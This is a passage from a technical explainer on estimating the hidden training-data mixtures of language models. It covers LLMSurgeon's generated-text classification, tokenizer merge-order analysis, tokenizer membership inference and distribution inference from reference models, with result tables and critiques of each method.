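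Now suppose the classifier can barely separate the sources, and the rows are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The average prediction for code is 0.52. The auditor subtracts 0.45 and divides by 0.1, which again gives 0.7. But if the measured average is 0.53, the estimate rises to 0.8, because dividing by 0.1 turns an error of one percentage point into an error of ten.

Generating more text reduces random error, but the amount required rises quickly as the classifier gets worse. If the classifier gives each text a single label, the auditor needs about 4,400 generated texts for a standard error of one percentage point with the better classifier and about 250,000 with the worse one. More text does not correct the error that arises when a classifier behaves differently on generated text than on real text. If the average probability each classifier gives to code is five percentage points lower on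 generated code than on real code, the better classifier's estimate falls from 70% to 65%, and the worse one's falls from 70% to 35%.

The correction is much older than language models. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for cases such as a pneumonia classifier that a hospital goes on using during an outbreak, when far more patients than usual have the disease. They learned afterwards that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966. They proved that the estimate approaches the true shares as the samples grow if three conditions hold:

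- The text within each source stays the same.
- The labelled data covers every source in the mixture.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which means that no row is a combination of the others.

A biased or inaccurate classifier can still meet these conditions. But Lipton and colleagues also show that the possible error grows as the matrix gets closer to breaking the third condition, and that the method is invalid if the classifier can't tell some of the sources apart at all.

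Marco Saerens and colleagues proposed another solution in 2002, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares with the matrix method. Their method starts from a guess at the shares and adjusts the classifier's probabilities for each text to fit that guess. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the shares stop changing much.

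When measurements are noisy, solving the equation directly can give impossible answers. In the example with the weak classifier, an average prediction of 0.44 would imply a code share of −10%. Luo and colleagues avoid this in LLMSurgeon by considering only shares that are non-negative and add up to one, and choosing those for which Cᵀπ is closest to p̄. However, this constraint may set the share of a real source to exactly zero.

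### LLMSurgeon's results

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to classify documents by source, using 5,000 documents from each. They gave each target model prompts meant to favour no source. They tested the method at three levels of detail, dividing the training data of general-purpose models into six sources, that of models trained on the Pile into 17, and that of StarCoder into 87 programming languages.

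For each model, the table compares LLMSurgeon's overlap accuracy with that of the best of 11 baselines. Most of the baselines add up the results of membership tests. The last column shows the score for guessing that every source has the same share, calculated from the true shares.

| Model | Sources | LLMSurgeon | Best baseline | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 6 | 95.1% | 40.1% | 35.1% |
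| Llama 65B | 6 | 94.3% | 46.5% | 35.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Amber | 6 | 78.9% | 41.6% | 41.5% |
| Pythia 12B | 17 | 66.0% | 52.9% | 52.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 17 | 63.2% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 17 | 61.9% | 58.8% | 52.3% |
| StarCoder | 87 | 30.4% | 27.5% | about 25% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the classifier, and the matrix correction adds little. On Llama 7B, the correction raises accuracy from 93.42% to 95.14%. The gain is between 0.9 and 1.7 points for the other general-purpose models and 3.9 points for StarCoder. The algebra gives reason to expect small gains, because there is little to correct when the classifier rarely confuses the sources, and the correction magnifies other errors when it often confuses them.

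The estimates can be badly wrong when sources are similar, as with the programming languages in StarCoder's training data. Java made up 13.0% of that data and JavaScript 9.7%, but LLMSurgeon estimated both at zero. It estimated Python at 27.0%, about three times its true share of 9.1%, and R, a statistics language, at about 5.5%, though its true share was below 0.1%.

Separating C4 from the rest of Common Crawl causes the same kind of failure. It cut the score for Llama 7B by more than half and the score for OLMo-1B from 94.46% to 19.52%. Mansour and Heckel's experiments suggest why OLMo-1B's score fell most. They compared seven web datasets in pairs, and the hardest pair for their classifier to separate was C4 and the web text in Dolma, the collection that OLMo-1B's developers used. An auditor's classifier could easily confuse the two.

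The method can work even when C4 and Common Crawl are kept separate. In a controlled experiment with small GPT-2 models, Luo and colleagues scored 87.53% this way on a mixture that was three-quarters web text. They had chosen the training data for that experiment themselves, but for Llama they had to rely on public versions of the two datasets, which may carry different traces from the versions Meta prepared.

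### How much the set-up matters

A prompt that suggests a particular kind of text can distort the estimate. Luo and colleagues compared six styles of prompt, with these results for three of the models:

| Prompt style | OLMo-1B | Llama 7B | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 94.5% | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Conversational | 85.2% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| Instructional | 80.5% | 89.4% | 70.3% |
| Mathematical | 79.5% | 79.6% | 67.2% |
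| Expository | 22.7% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| Coding | 22.7% | 66.7% | 36.8% |

Coding prompts naturally produce too much code. The results for expository prompts are harder to explain, because these prompts worked well on Llama 7B and Amber but failed completely on OLMo-1B. Neutral prompts were the most reliable overall, but on Amber they did 13 points worse than conversational ones. An auditor of a closed model would get several conflicting estimates and couldn't check them against the true training mix.

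The score also depends on the classifier and the number of reference documents. On Amber, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 59.6%, compared with 78.9% for DistilBERT. Using 10,000 reference documents per source instead of 5,000 raised Amber's score to 82.8% but lowered Llama 7B's from 95.1% to 92.4%.

Luo and colleagues chose neutral prompts, DistilBERT and 5,000 documents after comparing scores on models in their own benchmark, so the headline scores are probably somewhat too high. The 86.4% score on OLMo-3, the model they held out, is a fairer measure.

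They also ran the method on copies of Amber and OLMo-1B saved during training. The estimates for Amber's web and code shares swung widely partway through, and the researchers suggest that its developers may have changed the data over time. The swings could also have occurred because the classifier handles text from a half-trained model badly. For both models, the error fell sharply near the end of training.

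### Comparison with guesses

The membership baselines are weak, as Luo and colleagues partly acknowledge by saying they are not like-for-like. Each baseline tests 5,000 texts from every source, counts how many the test flags as training data, and rescales the counts to add up to one. If the test were perfect and the developer had used all of the sampled texts, it would flag 5,000 texts from every source, and the estimate would be equal shares whatever the real recipe was. Many of the baselines end up close to equal shares. On Llama 7B, for example, six of the 11 score within a point of a guess of equal shares.

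A more demanding baseline is to guess that a model's mixture matches another model's published recipe. Guessing OLMo-1B's recipe is slightly more accurate than the method on OLMo-3 and less accurate on OLMo-2. The first Llama model's recipe is a more natural default, because Meta published it before the other general-purpose models in the benchmark came out. The next table shows how well it predicts their mixtures, calculated from the shares that Luo and colleagues list.

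| Model | LLMSurgeon | Guess: same recipe as Llama |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Average | 87.2% | 86.8% |

For ordinary general-purpose models, the generated text adds little, on average, to what an informed outsider would have guessed from a recipe published in 2023.

The method does respond to real differences between models, however. Code made up 23.3% of Amber's training data, compared with 4.5% in Llama's recipe. LLMSurgeon estimated Amber's code share at 41.6%, which was too high but did reflect its unusually large amount of code. Using Llama's recipe as the estimate would have missed this difference. The method did less well at comparing the web shares of OLMo-1B and OLMo-2, which it estimated at 84.0% and 85.0%. The true figures were 81.1% and 95.5%.

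The GPT-2 experiment is useful because its mixtures were less predictable. Luo and colleagues trained three models on different mixtures of the same seven sources and scored the estimates on all seven. The balanced mixture had 20% each of Common Crawl, C4 and books, and 10% each of the other four. The book-heavy mixture was 70% books.

| Mixture | LLMSurgeon | Guess: equal shares | Guess: same recipe as Llama |
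|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75.6% | 82.9% | 53.0% |
| Web-heavy | 87.5% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| Book-heavy | 50.2% | 44.3% | 26.5% |

Guessing equal shares beats the method on the balanced mixture but does much worse on the web-heavy one. Neither guess matches the method across all three mixtures. This is better evidence than the high scores on ordinary models that generated text reveals something about the composition of the training data.

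Even so, the book-heavy result is poor. To score 50.2%, the method must have estimated the share of books at less than half, when it was really 70%. That error would have badly misled an auditor. Luo and colleagues attribute it to greater overlap between the sources, which makes the correction less stable.

### Where the errors fall

Overlap accuracy gives the most weight to the largest sources, so a method can score well even when its estimates of small sources are useless. For Llama 7B, the method estimated the share of web text at 81.58%, and the true figure is 81.59%. But it estimated arXiv papers at 0.07% and Stack Exchange posts at 0.06%, when each made up about 2.5% of the training mix by Luo and colleagues' figures. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a developer left a source out.

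By contrast, the method overestimated Wikipedia's share of the training data for OLMo-1B, OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Amber and Llama 7B. For OLMo-3, it estimated 8.31%, about 200 times the true share of 0.04%. Web pages and academic papers often contain encyclopedic writing, and a classifier limited to a short list of categories may label some of it as Wikipedia.

The largest error on OLMo-3 is for books, whose listed share is 12.60% and estimated share is 3.44%. But these "books" seem to be the academic PDFs in Ettinger and colleagues' mix. The method had no category for academic PDFs, so the result does not show whether it would have underestimated the share if they had been actual books.

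The reference figures for the earlier OLMo models have similar problems:

- For OLMo-2, the 1.5% listed as books matches the share of academic papers in the recipe from Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. That recipe's pretraining data has no separate source for books.
- For OLMo-1B, the figures for arXiv and Stack Exchange are close to the shares of academic papers and Reddit posts given by Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*. Their list contains neither arXiv nor Stack Exchange.

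LLMSurgeon estimated that arXiv and Stack Exchange each made up less than 0.1% of OLMo-1B's pretraining data. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the estimates may have been right.

For the three models trained on the Pile, Luo and colleagues left five of the Pile's sources off the classifier's list because of copyright, so the classifier had to assign any similar text to one of the remaining 17. The estimates also differed between models with the same training data. The true share of code was 8.8%, but the estimates were 4.2% for GPT-Neo, 17.1% for the smaller Pythia model and 18.2% for the larger one. Some of the variation must therefore come from how each model generates text or how the classifier labels it.

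Another possible cause of error is the unit of measurement. The recipes give shares of tokens, but the method averages over texts. If every generated text counts equally, a long academic paper has no more weight than a short web page. On OLMo-3, the estimates do look more like shares of documents:

| Source in OLMo-3's final pretraining mix | Share of tokens | Share of documents | LLMSurgeon's estimate |
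|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.9% | 13.6% | 12.4% |
| Academic PDFs (listed as books) | 13.6% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The method's accuracy on OLMo-3 would be about 90.5% instead of 86.4% if it were scored against document shares for all six sources. Some of the errors on the Pile fit this explanation too. For the smaller Pythia model, the method underestimated the share of PubMed Central, a collection of full-length medical papers, at 3.4% when the actual share was 16.7%. It overestimated the share of Enron emails, at 2.3% instead of 0.2%. But it also underestimated the share of PubMed abstracts, which doesn't fit the explanation because abstracts are short.

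By contrast, LLMSurgeon's estimate for OLMo-1B was close to code's share of tokens, not its share of documents. The estimate was 12.9%, while in Groeneveld and colleagues' figures code supplied 12.8% of the tokens in Dolma and 4.8% of the documents. One reason might be that the developers joined documents together and cut them into blocks of 2,048 tokens. A block is more likely to begin partway through a long document than a short one, so a model that starts writing as if at the beginning of a block would produce text resembling each source roughly in proportion to that source's tokens. This could depend on whether the prompt includes the marker that separates documents. Until someone tests this, an auditor cannot be sure whether to compare an estimate with a developer's token shares or its document shares.

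## Reading language and code shares from a tokenizer

An auditor can also estimate shares without generating any text, by examining the model's tokenizer. Developers build a tokenizer by running a program over a large sample of text, which produces an ordered list that depends on the sample's contents. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the shares of different languages, code and other sources from that list. The method is very accurate in controlled tests, but it estimates the composition of the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from that of the model's.

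### Byte-pair encoding

Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way of compressing data. A program splits the text into words and then into bytes, the units computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. The program counts every pair of neighbouring units within words and joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs. Each join is called a merge. The program repeats the counting and merging until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

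Suppose the text consists of "the" four times, "then" twice and "hen" three times.

| Step | Pair counts | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h+e 9, t+h 6, e+n 5 | h+e |
| 2 | t+he 6, he+n 5 | t+he |
| 3 | he+n 3, the+n 2 | he+n |
| 4 | the+n 2 | the+n |

The count for he+n falls from 5 to 3 after the second merge, because "then" now starts with the single token "the".

The finished tokenizer contains the merges in order but not their counts, though the order still gives some information about the counts. Here it shows that t+he was at least as common as he+n at the second step. If "hen" had appeared six times instead of three, he+n would have had a count of 8 and come second.

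Developers can't easily leave the merge order out of a tokenizer, because the tokenizer has to apply merges to new text in the order it learned them. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which means that no other pair was more common in the data after the first 51 merges. That pair is rare in prose and common in code, so the data must have included a lot of code.

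### From merges to shares

The auditor needs a sample of text from each category. For each step in the target tokenizer's list, the auditor applies all the earlier merges to the samples and counts the pairs. Let cᵢ(p) be how often pair p occurs per million bytes of category i at that step, and let kᵢ be the category's unknown share. If the tokenizer's next merge is m, then m must have been at least as common in the mixture as every other pair p:

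k₁c₁(m) + … + kₙcₙ(m) ≥ k₁c₁(p) + … + kₙcₙ(p).

Suppose there are just two categories, English prose and code, with these invented counts per million bytes:

| Pair | English prose | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t+h | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| space+space | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| i+n | 16,000 | 9,000 |

Let k be the share of code. If the first merge is t+h, that pair was at least as common as a double space:

20,000(1 − k) + 4,000k ≥ 1,000(1 − k) + 40,000k.

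This simplifies to k ≤ 19/55, so code makes up at most 34.5% of the data. If the double space comes second, it was at least as common as i+n. The first merge does not change either count, so

1,000(1 − k) + 40,000k ≥ 16,000(1 − k) + 9,000k,

which gives k ≥ 15/46, or at least 32.6%. Two merges have narrowed the share of code to a range of two percentage points. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives an inequality for every pair that it beat.

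The auditor's samples are not the developer's exact text, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore add slack variables, which are non-negative amounts by which an inequality may fail. There is one for each merge, vₘ, and one for each competing pair, vₚ:

vₘ + vₚ + k₁c₁(m) + … + kₙcₙ(m) ≥ k₁c₁(p) + … + kₙcₙ(p).

The method then finds the shares that need the least total slack. A pair that is too common in the auditor's samples may break thousands of inequalities, but a single slack variable, vₚ, relaxes all of them. The total slack and the inequalities use only weighted sums of the unknowns, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

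The program is hard to solve because even a shortened list of merges can produce tens of billions of inequalities. Hayase and colleagues start by assuming equal shares and no slack, and find the inequalities that these values break. They solve the program with only those inequalities, check the new answer against the full set, add any that it breaks, and repeat. An answer that breaks none is the best solution to the full program, because it was already the best under fewer restrictions. Checking is fast because a merge usually changes a few hundred pair counts at most. The whole calculation took a few minutes for easy cases and up to a day for commercial tokenizers.

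### Accuracy on known mixtures

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each setting, each on 10 gigabytes of text with randomly chosen category shares. They used up to a gigabyte per category as reference text. They measured shares in bytes and reported the logarithm of the mean squared error, so a drop of 1 means the squared error is ten times smaller. The table converts these figures into a typical error per category.

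| Categories | Log₁₀ mean squared error | Typical error, percentage points | Random guess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 natural languages | −7.69 | 0.014 | 1.2 |
| 5 programming languages | −6.46 | 0.06 | 20 |
| 30 programming languages | −5.98 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 5 English sources | −3.74 | 1.3 | 20 |

With 112 languages, the average share is only 0.9%, so even a random guess has a small error in percentage points. The method's error is almost 90 times smaller than a random guess's. Two simpler methods did much worse. One measured how compactly the tokenizer encodes each language, and the other assigned each token to the language in which it is most common. The better of the two had a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points on the 112 languages.

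The rows differ because pair frequencies vary more between some categories than others. Natural languages have distinct vocabularies, while programming languages share brackets, indentation and English variable names. The five English sources were web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, and all but code use mostly the same words. Even for these sources, an error of 1.3 points would be good enough for most audits.

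### When the reference text differs

These tests were favourable because the reference text came from the same collections as the tokenizers' data. Hayase and colleagues also trained tokenizers on web text in ten languages and used Wikipedia in the same languages as reference text. The log error rose from −7.66 to −3.53, or from a typical error of 0.015 points to one of 1.7 points. This is still much better than random guessing, which has a typical error of 12 points. As they added more Wikipedia text, the error fell at first and then rose again.

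They also tested what happens when the auditor's list of categories is incomplete, by removing between 1 and 50 of the 112 languages from the reference text. The errors for the remaining languages grew as the missing languages made up more of the data, but the estimates stayed much better than random.

Tokenizers that start from characters instead of bytes, such as those for Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma models, are harder to analyse. On mixtures of ten languages, the log error for such tokenizers was −4.09, a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. Hayase and colleagues think this is because a writing system with many characters spreads its text over many pairs, so its merges come later in the list. They used only the first 3,000 merges in this test, which would make languages with such writing systems look rarer than they were.

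A more recent test suggests the errors can be larger in realistic conditions. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, applied the linear program to tokenizers trained on datasets that differed from the reference text. The program's mean relative error was 9.1% for a mix of four languages and 15.1% for a mix of web text, encyclopedic or literary text, code and mathematics. It greatly overestimated the share of web text in the latter mix.

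They compared the linear program with their own method, which estimates each token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary. Earlier tokens are generally more frequent, and the relation between position and frequency is similar for tokenizers trained on different text. The method then divides each token's estimated frequency among the categories according to how often the token appears in each category's reference text. Its error was about 3% for languages and also well below the linear program's for the other mix. However, both true mixtures had equal shares, so guessing equal shares would have given no error.

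The tokenizer for SmolLM, a family of small open models, is a better test because its developers published an uneven mixture of 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic text and 1.6% Python code. Zhang, Ren and colleagues used similar public datasets as reference text and report a mean relative error of 9.1% for the linear program and about 6% for their own method.

Suitable reference text is especially hard to find for Chinese. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained tokenizers on samples of 11 public Chinese datasets. They measured what share of the tokens with at least three Chinese characters, weighted by frequency, was "polluted", a category that includes pornography, gambling, unofficial games and meaningless fragments. The polluted share was 0.5% in the cleanest dataset, 25% in mC4 (a multilingual version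 of C4) and 83% in OSCAR. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, it rose from 35% in 2021 to 63% in 2023 and 80% in 2026.

Hayase and colleagues took their reference text for natural languages from OSCAR, though perhaps from a different release. If a developer had removed most of this material, the Chinese in the tokenizer's data would be very different from the Chinese in the reference text. This might help explain the odd estimate that Chinese made up only 0.8% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer, the same share as Georgian.

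### Estimates for commercial tokenizers

Many developers of closed models publish their tokenizers because customers pay by the token and want to predict their costs. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists downloadable tokenizers from OpenAI, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek. In August 2026, Zhang, Ren and colleagues noted that the vocabularies of the ChatGPT, Qwen and DeepSeek families were still public, but the data behind them was not. Anthropic is an exception because it kept Claude 3's tokenizer private, although it published the one that the first two generations of Claude seem to have shared.

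In 2024, Hayase and colleagues estimated the following shares for ten published tokenizers. The rest of each tokenizer's data is English text other than books.

| Tokenizer first released with | Code | Languages other than English | English books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 39.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama | 19.2% | 31.7% | 23.1% |
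| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 30.2% | 48.5% | 8.5% |
| Mistral | 25.8% | 16.6% | 21.5% |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.3% | 46.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15.2% | 2.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude | 57.5% | 3.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma | 25.9% | 28.4% | 12.8% |

The auditor sometimes has to remove merges from the list before using it. The first 1,395 merges in Gemma's tokenizer join only line breaks, tabs and spaces, and its developers seem to have added them by hand. Hayase and colleagues removed these merges because treating them as the most frequent pairs would have given false inequalities.

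The language estimates fit what developers had disclosed. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English, and the estimate is 99.1% English. Mistral had advertised its models' ability in English, French, Italian, German and Spanish, and these are the five most common languages in the estimate. For Llama, code and the 20 languages Meta had named make up 95.7% of the estimate. Most of these disclosures list languages without giving their shares, so they are stronger evidence that the method can detect which languages were present than that its exact percentages are right.

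The book shares are more doubtful. All ten estimates are at least 6.8%. GPT-2's is 15.4%, which would be a lot for training data that consisted of web pages linked from Reddit, though OpenAI's researchers did find some books in it. Hayase and colleagues suggest that developers may favour books for building tokenizers because books use more standard vocabulary than the web. The method may also overestimate books. Separating English sources was its hardest task in the controlled tests, and the developers' web text may have resembled the reference books more than the reference web pages.

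### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

Meta reported the data shares for the first Llama model. The next table compares them with Hayase and colleagues' estimates for the tokenizer's training data, and shows how misleading it can be to treat the tokenizer's data as the model's.

| Source | Estimate from the tokenizer | Reported for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.3% (English only) | 82.0% |
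| Code | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Books | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Academic papers | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 6.7% (English only) | 4.5% (20 languages) |
| Stack Exchange | – | 2.0% |
| Other languages | 31.7% | No separate figure |

If the auditor counted all text in other languages as web pages, the overlap accuracy for the model's mixture would be 59%. Guessing that the training data was entirely web text would score 82%.

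Hayase and colleagues conclude from the book share that Meta built Llama's tokenizer from a different mix of text than the model's pretraining data. Tong and colleagues list the tokenizer as trained on that pretraining data. The estimated 31.7% share for languages other than English is stronger evidence of a difference than the book share. It is far too high for the model's data, which was mainly English and only 4.5% multilingual Wikipedia, and the method measures languages best. Its typical error on this kind of tokenizer was about one percentage point.

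A developer may have good reasons to train a tokenizer on different data from the model. A tokenizer built mostly from English splits other languages into many short tokens, which makes them slower and more expensive to process. Hayase and colleagues point out that developers often design a tokenizer with future models in mind, so its data may indicate their plans. The two datasets can also match. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large public training collection and a tokenizer built from a representative sample of it.

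Reuse creates a bigger problem, because the tokenizer may be older than the model or come from another developer:

- GPT-3 uses GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-4 uses GPT-3.5's.
- Llama 3's tokenizer starts with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's, followed by 27,744 of Meta's own. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the added merges, which show what Meta wanted to improve.
- OLMo and Pythia both use the tokenizer of GPT-NeoX, an earlier EleutherAI model, which EleutherAI built from the Pile. Its merges are informative about Pythia's training data, which was also the Pile, but not about OLMo's.

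*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's vocabulary for o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss models. The 39% estimate for languages other than English therefore applies to all these models' tokenizers, but it can't be used to tell whether OpenAI changed the training data mixture between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

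The unit matters here too, because the linear program estimates shares of bytes, which can differ from shares of documents. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, chose languages for its models' training data in proportion to the amount of text available in each, but then drew whole documents, so languages with long documents ended up with a larger share of the bytes. Russian rose from 32.9% of the bytes in the original multilingual collection to 54.2% in the sample, while Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%.

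### What unusual tokens reveal

Individual tokens can also give evidence about the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined the Chinese tokens with more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. A panel of experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly phrases from gambling and pornography sites. The share was 1.0% for Qwen's recent models, 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and zero for GPT-4.

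These percentages count entries in a vocabulary, so they do not mean that nearly half of GPT-4o's Chinese training text was spam. To estimate amounts of text, Zhang, Wang and colleagues fitted a line relating a token's position in the vocabulary to its frequency, the approach that Zhang, Ren and colleagues later refined. They tested it on mC4, where they could count the polluted text directly. The method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, and the true figure was 2.14%. (The later figure of 25% for mC4 is a share of longer tokens only.)

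They then applied the method to one token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese adult-film performer. From the token's position, they estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. They divided this by the name's share of the text on a typical page containing it, and estimated that related web pages made up 0.5% of the Chinese text. As a check, they added such pages to the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer. The name was at position 181,497 in the new vocabulary, close to 185,946 in GPT-4o's.

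This supports the general approach, but the 0.5% figure is hard to interpret. The paper describes it once as a share of GPT-4o's training data and once as a share of the Chinese part, which would be much less text. The Pile is mostly English, so the check does not settle which is right. The researchers also conclude that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese greeting. But the two tokens have almost the same position, and the formula multiplies each token's frequency by its length in bytes. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so almost all the difference comes from length.

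Rare tokens can also help with membership inference for whole websites. Tong and colleagues presented the first such method for tokenizers at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They took about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites in C4 and trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites. To test a site, they used 96 reference tokenizers, some trained with its pages and some without, and noted which tokens appeared only when the site was included. They then checked how many of these tokens were in the target tokenizer's vocabulary.

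With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the method gave a site from the training data a higher score than a site from outside it 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For sites with 800 to 1,200 pages, the figure was 88%. Comparing the order of the merges did no better than chance.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why merge order is useful for estimating mixtures but not for detecting whether a particular website was included. The order of common merges depends on the whole collection, so one website barely affects it, and common strings become tokens whether or not the site is included. But a rare string may be just below the frequency it needs to enter the vocabulary, and a single site that uses it often can raise it above that threshold. Their method therefore measures how much of a site's text consists of tokens that are rare in the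 reference tokenizers. It raised the 77% figure to 87.5% and needed only 20 reference tokenizers. It also kept working when they randomised the merge order, which a developer might do to hide the data's origin.

Both sets of tests used reference text from the same collection as the target's data, and the target tokenizers were trained on only about 840,000 pages. A commercial developer probably uses far more text for a vocabulary of similar size. A string would then have to occur many more times to become a token, so a website of a thousand pages would be much less likely to determine whether it does.

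## Learning the relation from models trained on known mixtures

The text that a model generates does not follow its training mixture exactly, and its tokenizer may come from different data. An auditor can find out by experiment how a mixture affects a model, by training many reference models on known mixtures and measuring how each one behaves, such as how often it uses certain words or how well it predicts certain texts. The auditor then fits a statistical model that predicts the mixture from these measurements, and applies it to the same measurements of the target model.

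This approach can correct for distortions that nobody understands. If models trained in a certain way always write too little code, the reference models will too, and the fitted relation will account for it. But the correction is right only if the reference models resemble the target in architecture, amount of training and the text within each source.

### Early tests on small models

Security researchers developed this approach, which they call property inference or distribution inference, to show that a released model can reveal facts about private training data. In an early example, *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013), Ateniese, Felici and colleagues tried to tell whether a speech recogniser had learned only from speakers with an Indian English accent. They trained recognisers on different sets of recordings, then trained a second classifier on the numbers that each recogniser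 stored for each speech sound. This classifier labelled 91% of the sounds correctly, and 97% when they used only the five sounds that differed most between accents.

Ateniese and colleagues also trained 70 classifiers of internet traffic, half of them on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half on web traffic that never went there. The second classifier was 96% accurate, but it judged the traffic classifiers by their support vectors, which are training records that they keep, so it could partly recognise Google traffic directly. The task was also easier because they chose extreme training sets and asked only yes-or-no questions about them.

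*Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (Ganju, 2018) applied the idea to deep neural networks, using only their architecture and weights. The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so equivalent networks can have their weights in different orders. Treating each layer as an unordered set of neurons worked better than sorting the neurons or treating the network as a graph.

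Ganju's team reported 97% accuracy at telling networks trained on census records that were 38% women from networks trained on records that were 65% women. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, repeated the experiment and got a similar result. When they then used separate records for the reference models and the targets, and kept dataset size and label balance the same, accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The original method had mostly picked up differences between the datasets other than the proportion of women. An auditor and a developer may legitimately use the same public datasets, but a method that relies on this overlap could fail on private data.

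### How finely two shares can be told apart

Suri and Evans define distribution inference as a game. A trainer secretly picks one of two candidate distributions, such as emails of which either 50% or 80% are negative in tone, and trains a model on a sample from it. The auditor knows both candidates, examines the model and guesses which one the trainer picked.

Accuracy in this game depends on how different the candidates are, so Suri and Evans convert it into a number of records. They ask how many records someone would have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well. If the two shares are p and q, with p the smaller, and the auditor is right with probability ω, the number is

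n = log[4ω(1 − ω)] / log r,

where r is the larger of p/q and (1 − q)/(1 − p). For example, distinguishing 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy gives n = 42.

The formula comes from an upper bound on accuracy, so n is only a minimum and can be far too low when the shares are close. Someone who drew 42 records would distinguish a share of 50% from one of 52% only about 55% of the time, and would need about 6,800 records to do so 95% of the time.

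They use a different formula when the auditor estimates the share itself. If the true share is α and the average squared error is e, then n = α(1 − α)/e. Here n is the sample size at which an ordinary survey would have the same average squared error, so it is easier to interpret than the n in the other formula.

Suri and Evans tested their methods on models that predict income from census records, detect smiles or gender in photographs of celebrities, and predict age from X-rays of hands. They trained 800 reference models for each distribution and fed their weights to a neural network. The table shows the smallest difference between two shares that their best method could detect with at least 75% accuracy. It also shows the typical error of their direct estimates of the share, calculated from their mean squared errors, and the typical error of always answering 50%.

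| Training data | Share to infer | Smallest detectable difference, points | Typical error, points | Always answering 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Women | 50 | 23 | 32 |
| Census | White people | 60 | 30 | 32 |
| Celebrity photographs | Women | 50 | 17 | 32 |
| Celebrity photographs | Young people | 60 | 22 | 32 |
| Hand X-rays | Female patients | 20 | 3 | about 20 |

Except on the X-rays, errors of this size would make the method useless for sources with small shares.

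Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, did better without using the weights. They trained reference models on each of two candidate distributions, then checked which group's predictions were closer to the target's. On census records, average accuracy at distinguishing between different shares of women in the training data rose from 73.0% with five reference models per distribution to 89.7% with 400.

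Accuracy also depended on how closely the reference models resembled the target. When Suri and colleagues compared different types of model on the census data, average accuracy was 86.9% if the reference models and the target had a similar capacity to fit complicated patterns, and 72.7% if they did not.

### Finetuned language models

A language model might reveal more than these classifiers because it is trained to reproduce the text itself. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested this with a benchmark called PropInfer. They finetuned models on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female, then tried to recover that percentage.

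The models were finetuned in two ways. In chat-completion mode, the model learned to predict the whole conversation. In question-and-answer mode, it learned to predict only the doctor's reply and not the patient's message, which usually reveals the patient's gender.

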